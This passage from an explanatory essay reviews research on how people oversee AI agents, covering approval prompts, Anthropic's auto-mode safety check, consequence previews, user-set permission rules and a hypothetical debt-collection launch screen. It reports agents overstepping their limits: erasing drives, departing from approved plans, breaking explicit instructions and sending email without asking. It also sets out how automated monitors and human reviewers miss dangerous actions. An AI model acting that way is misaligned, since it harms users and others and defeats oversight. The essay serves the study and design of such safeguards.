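In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) added a victim, a charity that could lose money because of false reports. They had 600 people tell a human or AI agent how strongly to put profit before accuracy. People asked for more misconduct from AI agents than from human ones, and the difference was clearer than in the earlier studies with written instructions. This experiment and Engelmann's both share authors with the original research, so neither is a fully independent replication.

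Purcell and colleagues also let 300 observers pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the delegator's gain in favour of the charity. Observers flagged more unethical requests more often, whether the agent was a human or an AI. Once these flags were counted, the harm from delegating to AI disappeared. This is encouraging evidence for independent review, but flagging protected the charity by reversing the gain. The result doesn't show that people would ask for less misconduct if they expected somebody to check.

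People may be more willing to delegate a decision to an AI when they know it has real consequences. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked participants to choose between funding a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven. Depending on their group, participants could also leave the choice to an AI or to another participant. In the larger of the two experiments, the share who left it to the AI rose from 25.9% when the donation was hypothetical to 29.7% when it was real. The share who left it to another participant fell from 20.7% to 15.9%.

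People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI. They may have handed over the choice to escape responsibility, as Hüholt and Szech suspect, or cared less from the start. In the smaller experiment, the most common reason people gave for choosing the AI was that it would decide better (44%), while only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. But participants rated AI's moral abilities higher when they could delegate a real decision to it, so some of this confidence may have been an excuse.

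None of these experiments showed delegators the individual people their instruction would affect, and no published trial seems to do so when someone launches an AI agent. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the die-roll studies, the researchers call for interfaces that make it "harder to hide behind the machine" and describe designing them as a key challenge for future research.

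### When people want the agent to ask first

Extra questions at launch take time, so designers need to know which actions justify them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

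In one task, which the researchers classed as moderate in stakes, the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor. In another, classed as high in stakes, it identified the final version of an assignment and checked that nothing was missing. The students wanted much more strongly to be asked first about the email (4.65) than about the assignment (2.40), and they trusted the agent less with the email (3.10 against 3.80). All 20 objected that it had sent the email without asking. One of them had told it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review.

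Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action they had not authorised even if the agent did it well. They attribute it to the action being both irreversible and visible to outsiders. But they classify both tasks as irreversible, which undermines irreversibility as an explanation. A simpler explanation is that the agent contacted somebody in one task and only gave advice in the other. The researchers accept that the tasks differed in several ways and that they can't tell which difference mattered. Students also rated the email task least successful, so the email's quality may have contributed to their regret.

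The study measured what students wanted, not whether a confirmation step would improve their decisions. They worried mostly about their own message reaching a professor, rather than about harm to the recipient. Still, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews, so many users would probably welcome a preview before an agent contacts other people.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose deliberately adding "cognitive friction" to the oversight of AI agents. They worry that people who oversee agents will keep formal authority but lose any "moral connection to the result". The system would let routine, low-risk work run without interruption but require a justification or manual intervention when it met greater uncertainty or something unexpected. Agents would also ask for explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence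 actions.

They also want agents to notice when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough to question, and then challenge the user or ask a human to check. An agent that replied "Do you want me to threaten these people?" would address deniability directly by forcing the user to say yes or no.

Tomašev and colleagues want friction to depend on the situation because users may become habituated to it. But the friction would then be only as good as the system's judgement of what is risky. An agent that is confidently wrong about a debt would have no reason to stop. They report no trial of the proposal, and someone would have to read the justification it requires, as with any other typed reason.

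### A launch screen for 4,000 overdue debts

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to collect 4,000 overdue household debts. The simplest launch screen shows the number of accounts, the goal "maximize recovery" and a start button. An agent with that goal might offer payment plans, but it might also message people every day, invent deadlines or threaten lawsuits the company doesn't intend to file. The manager who pressed the button could truthfully say she hadn't asked for these tactics.

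A second version could make her see and decide more before she starts. Nobody has tested this screen, and all its details are invented.

| What the screen adds | Imagined text | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tactics | "The agent may send one reminder a week and offer payment plans. It must not invent deadlines or make empty threats of court action." | People were more honest when they wrote explicit rules than when they set a goal, and specific prohibitions restrained language models best |
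| The people it will contact | "4,000 households. 510 have told us about illness or job loss. 320 say they do not owe the money." | No direct test. A preview of the program's reports did not reduce cheating in the die-roll game |
| What nobody can undo | "You cannot recall a message. A report to a credit agency may cost someone a loan." | Students wanted to approve an email to a professor, but much less often a check of their files |
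| Who answers for it | "Started by Dana Ruiz. An independent reviewer will ask you to explain 40 of these cases." | Students in a flight simulator checked the computer more when they had to justify their accuracy, and observers flagged unethical instructions |

The list of tactics has the best support, but only if the manager has to choose the tactics herself. If the company fills in the list and she only clicks "accept", she can blame the company. The tactics should also have blunt names, because Engelmann's results suggest that fewer managers would tick "threaten court cases we will not bring" than "use a firmer tone".

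The second line might work even if it arouses no sympathy. If the screen has a button for excluding the 320 households that dispute the debt, a manager who learns about them can leave them out until someone has checked. Without the button, she could do no more with the number than a Texas driver can with the death toll. The screen also shouldn't offer to "let the agent decide" about these households, since Hüholt and Szech's results suggest that some people would gladly accept.

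If the manager's employer has already set the tactics and the recovery target, the last line could make her a moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions she had little control over. She therefore needs the power to change the plan or cancel it.

A trial could randomly give managers the plain screen, the full one, or a version missing one of the four lines, all with the same invented accounts. Suppose 200 of the 320 disputed debts are mistakes and the other 3,800 debts are genuine. A manager who presses the plain start button lets the agent pursue all 200 mistaken debts, a harmful-approval rate of 100%. If she sets aside every disputed debt, that rate falls to 0%, and the agent can still pursue 3,680 of the 3,800 genuine debts, a legitimate-approval rate of 97%. If the screen frightens her into cancelling the whole job, both rates fall to zero. The researchers would also need to count the harsh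 tactics she allowed against people who do owe money, and repeat the launch weekly for several months to see whether she keeps reading the screen.

Even a manager who reads every line can only make decisions about what the screen shows. When the agent meets a case her rules don't cover, such as a relative answering on behalf of someone who has died, it has to guess or stop and ask.

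## Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents that ask for a user's approval usually do so for one action at a time. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex may ask before running a command or changing a file, and office agents may ask before sending an email. The request is a form of confirmation friction, and it is often a person's last chance to stop the agent from doing harm.

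### Commands without their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical approval prompt. A user had told Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and then searched for the result. One option was "Yes, and don't ask again" for that kind of edit. A programmer could work out what the code would do, but the prompt did not show the file before and after the change. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because a request to run "python3 setup.py" names a script without showing its contents.

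Tools also differ in which actions need approval. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot prompted the user before editing a file inside the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended either to interrupt the user constantly or to let a second AI model review the actions, with little explanation or user control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that its permissions covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to give it in advance. They also could not set any browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

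Many users admit that they don't read every request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". These figures are self-reported, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower.

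Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including cases where an agent erased an entire drive. Weak user review contributed to the misuse in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had told them too little (a few involved both). Among cases that caused harm or demonstrated a way to cause it, 40% of those with a known outcome involved some permanent loss. The reports can't show how often approval works, because people are more likely to post about losing data than about a prompt that prevented the loss.

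### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) offers the largest test of approval so far. It explains why most individual and team subscribers would no longer see a prompt for each action. Instead, an automated check would review the agent's actions and block dangerous ones.

Users had been approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Nearly all the commands may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans. They may well think harder about plans, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, which can be too complicated, use the wrong software or fail to match the request without being dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many plans were harmful, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about safety.

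The experiment is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through its automated check. It reports the totals and the cases where the two disagreed, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

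| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89.0%. If either could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

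The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, stopping 5.2% of them compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Perhaps the commands that got past the check also looked more innocent to people. But the testers worked without the check, and a person who sees only the few requests that software can't settle might read them more closely.

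Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the decline, but people who click fast also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached the fiftieth may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. It says business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a mistake, so an engineer whose own company's database is at risk might read more carefully than they did.

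The experiment also produced only a harmful-approval rate. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused and the check blocked, so a legitimate-approval rate cannot be calculated. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that in 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has changed the check since then.

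Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

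In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safe. He points out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would make many approvals unnecessary.

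For moral proximity, the experiment's most important limit is the kind of harm involved. The dangers Anthropic describes are mainly technical, such as deleted data, leaked code and excessive access rights. Deleting a database can hurt thousands of customers, but a prompt that shows the command doesn't mention them. The experiment is strong evidence that people approve technically damaging actions among routine requests. It doesn't show whether they would as readily approve sending a threatening letter to a named person.

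### Telling the user what the action will complete

Some harmful actions look harmless even to a careful reader. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user would have to remember what the agent put in the file several steps earlier to see that this breaks the original instruction.

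The researchers designed a consequence preview for such cases. It shows the user's instruction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence about the combined effect, in this case that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open the records behind that sentence. The preview leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the instruction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, tested four interfaces, with 20 people on each. Every participant judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

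| What the interface showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

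Harmful approvals fell by 31 percentage points from the first interface to the last, while legitimate approvals fell by only six, so participants became more discerning, not just more reluctant to approve. Most of the improvement, about 22 points, came from giving people more information. Organising that information by consequence accounted for the other eight, but this effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. People decided about five seconds faster with the consequence preview than with the log, so the preview's lower rate of harmful approvals can't be due to extra time.

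The preview did not help with every kind of hidden harm. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the preview and 7 of 30 with the log. A one-sentence preview may compress such a chain too much.

Half of the requests in this study were harmful, which must have kept participants on their guard. Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and reviewers somehow performed as well as the participants did, reviewing all 1,000 with the consequence preview would take about nine hours, compared with four and a half with the short description. A reviewer using the preview would also refuse about 142 harmless requests and have a one-in-four chance of approving the harmful one. In practice, people would stop reading long before the end. The preview makes more sense for the few requests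 that software has already flagged.

A preview also depends on software to work out the consequence correctly. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 107 of 120 violations. If it misses a violation, the preview could look reassuring, much as an outdated record would have reassured anyone reviewing the Minab strike. The researchers recognise this danger and propose a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, to see whether people notice.

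The same program can block actions without asking anybody. In tests with two small language models, it cut the runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software decide clear cases and sending a person only the uncertain ones, with any missing evidence stated.

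### Rules written in advance

Letting users set permissions for types of action before the agent starts can also reduce interruptions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. The participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

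One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | User's own rules |
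|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. The difference from the group asked to approve each action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the group with the AI model did not. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the participants she had assigned at random.

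Some unrequested actions were harmless. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and many would probably have welcomed the help. Still, participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a system protects people.

The second group's results also suggest why Anthropic's check may work as well as it does. Yan's model referred every unrequested action to a person, and people approved 46% of them. When Anthropic's check blocks an action, it normally sends the refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. The user has to approve actions manually only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a tired user has few chances to overrule the check by reflex.

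### Approving the plan

A plan lets the user judge the whole job at once, usually while she is still thinking about the job. She can see, for instance, that the plan includes contacting customers, which might not be obvious from the agent's first 30 commands. But the agent may not follow the plan.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and found 6,623. In about 12% of these, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, often from a plan the user had approved, and in 13% it broke an explicit instruction. In another 4% it took a serious step without asking, while only 1% were complaints that it asked too often. Reddit users post about what annoys or alarms them, so these shares don't show how common each problem is.

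The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples of such failures. The types they considered most serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this pattern, since people who had never experienced a failure rated it as more serious and less noticeable. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to rely on users to spot the worst problems by watching the agent work.

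Mittal and colleagues want interfaces to help people oversee their "mandate", meaning their expectations of how the agent should do the job. Before starting, the agent would show how it had understood the task, perhaps with a full rehearsal. During the work, the interface would group actions by goal and mark departures from what the user wanted. Afterwards, the user would get evidence such as screenshots instead of the agent's own account. The researchers haven't tested these proposals, but the invoice example shows their appeal, because sending the file was an acceptable action that violated the user's mandate.

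Checkpoints during a task are a compromise between approving a plan and approving every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Participants finished about 14% faster with checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. Correcting a mistake early keeps the agent from building on it. However, the experiment measured wasted time and did not involve harm to others.

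### Asking only about what nobody can undo

If the user can reverse an action, she doesn't need to approve it beforehand. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a software gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocks some, allows others and sends the rest to a person. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes a workflow that requires human approval just before the irreversible step and records it. Its experiments show that this is feasible, but they don't compare it with the approval systems companies already use.

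Zhong and colleagues went further and made more actions reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, letting agents inspect what each command had changed. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks, and in the other three the user could still discard the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But the researchers did not test whether real users would catch the remaining damage in the final review, which is another approval prompt.

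Whether an action can be reversed is a better measure of harm to files than of harm to people. Nobody can make a recipient forget a cruel message. Even read-only access can have irreversible effects if the agent passes on what it reads, yet 98% of Salerno's respondents were more willing to grant it than other permissions. A company would have to classify actions by their possible effects on other people as well as their effects on its data.

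### Who feels responsible under each scheme

No experiment has compared the four main schemes directly, so the last column of this table is an inference from research on how people judge their own part in an outcome.

| Scheme | Main advantage | Main weakness | Likely effect on the user's sense of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | The user can stop any action she recognises as harmful | People stop reading, and a harmful result may consist of harmless-looking steps | Weak at each click, although every click leaves a record that others can use to blame her |
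| Approve a plan | The user judges the purpose and method together | The agent may depart from the plan | Strong for what the plan specifies, weak for what the agent improvises |
| Approve only irreversible acts | The few prompts that remain deserve attention | Software must recognise which acts are irreversible | Fairly strong, if the prompts are rare and show the consequence |
| Leave it to an automated check | Software doesn't get tired | It misses some dangers and may have a narrow idea of harm | Probably weak, because the user may assume that the software has approved the action |

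The best evidence for the plan comes from two experiments in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), in which people instructed a computer to act for them. People tend to underestimate the time between their action and an event they feel they caused. By this measure, participants felt that they had caused the computer's immediate response but not the final outcome. When asked directly, though, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

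Approving a plan to "send a final demand to 900 households" is a more specific instruction than clicking "yes" to a line of code, which most people wouldn't find meaningful. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers can't rely on instinct to make people feel responsible and should prompt them to reflect. But their second experiment used a game, and they measured how people saw their own role, not whether they refused to cause harm.

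The user also needs a real choice. If she can't tell what a command does, or if refusing it means abandoning the day's work, the "no" button on the approval prompt amounts to one of the pseudo-choices that Faas and colleagues warn against.

Other people may hold the person who approves an AI agent's actions responsible, even if she had little say in them. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which people attributed more responsibility to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human. In a scenario about serious wrongdoing in bank lending, the difference was 14 points on a 100-point scale. So working with an AI doesn't always dilute responsibility, and it may make the only human in the team a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for failures she had little control over.

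The user still has a part in the decision when an automated check is used, because the check has to determine what she has authorised. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, is not consent to overwrite its history. A vague instruction gives the user deniability, and the software can also treat it as permission for something she never considered.

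The debt-collection agent from the previous section would expose a weakness in each scheme. If the manager had to approve all 4,000 messages with a consequence preview, at 33 seconds each, she would need about 37 hours. Limiting prompts to irreversible acts would not reduce her workload, since no sent message can be taken back. A plan could require the agent to stop whenever someone reports a death, but whoever writes the plan has to think of that in advance. An automated check might not flag a message that would frighten a bereaved relative, which none of Anthropic's default rules for blocking actions mentions. Those rules fall into four groups, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with shared systems.

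Combining approval of a plan with review of individual messages looks more promising. The manager could approve a plan that names the permitted tactics, and software could hold for her review any message that uses other tactics or involves a death, an illness or a disputed debt. If that left 40 cases, she could review them in about 22 minutes. The prompt might read, "The account holder's daughter says he died in March. The next message threatens him with court." A trial in which most of the held messages were harmless could show some managers this wording and others the same facts as a list of codes. If the first group stopped more of the harmful messages and still approved the harmless ones, the wording would have improved their decisions beyond what the facts alone did.
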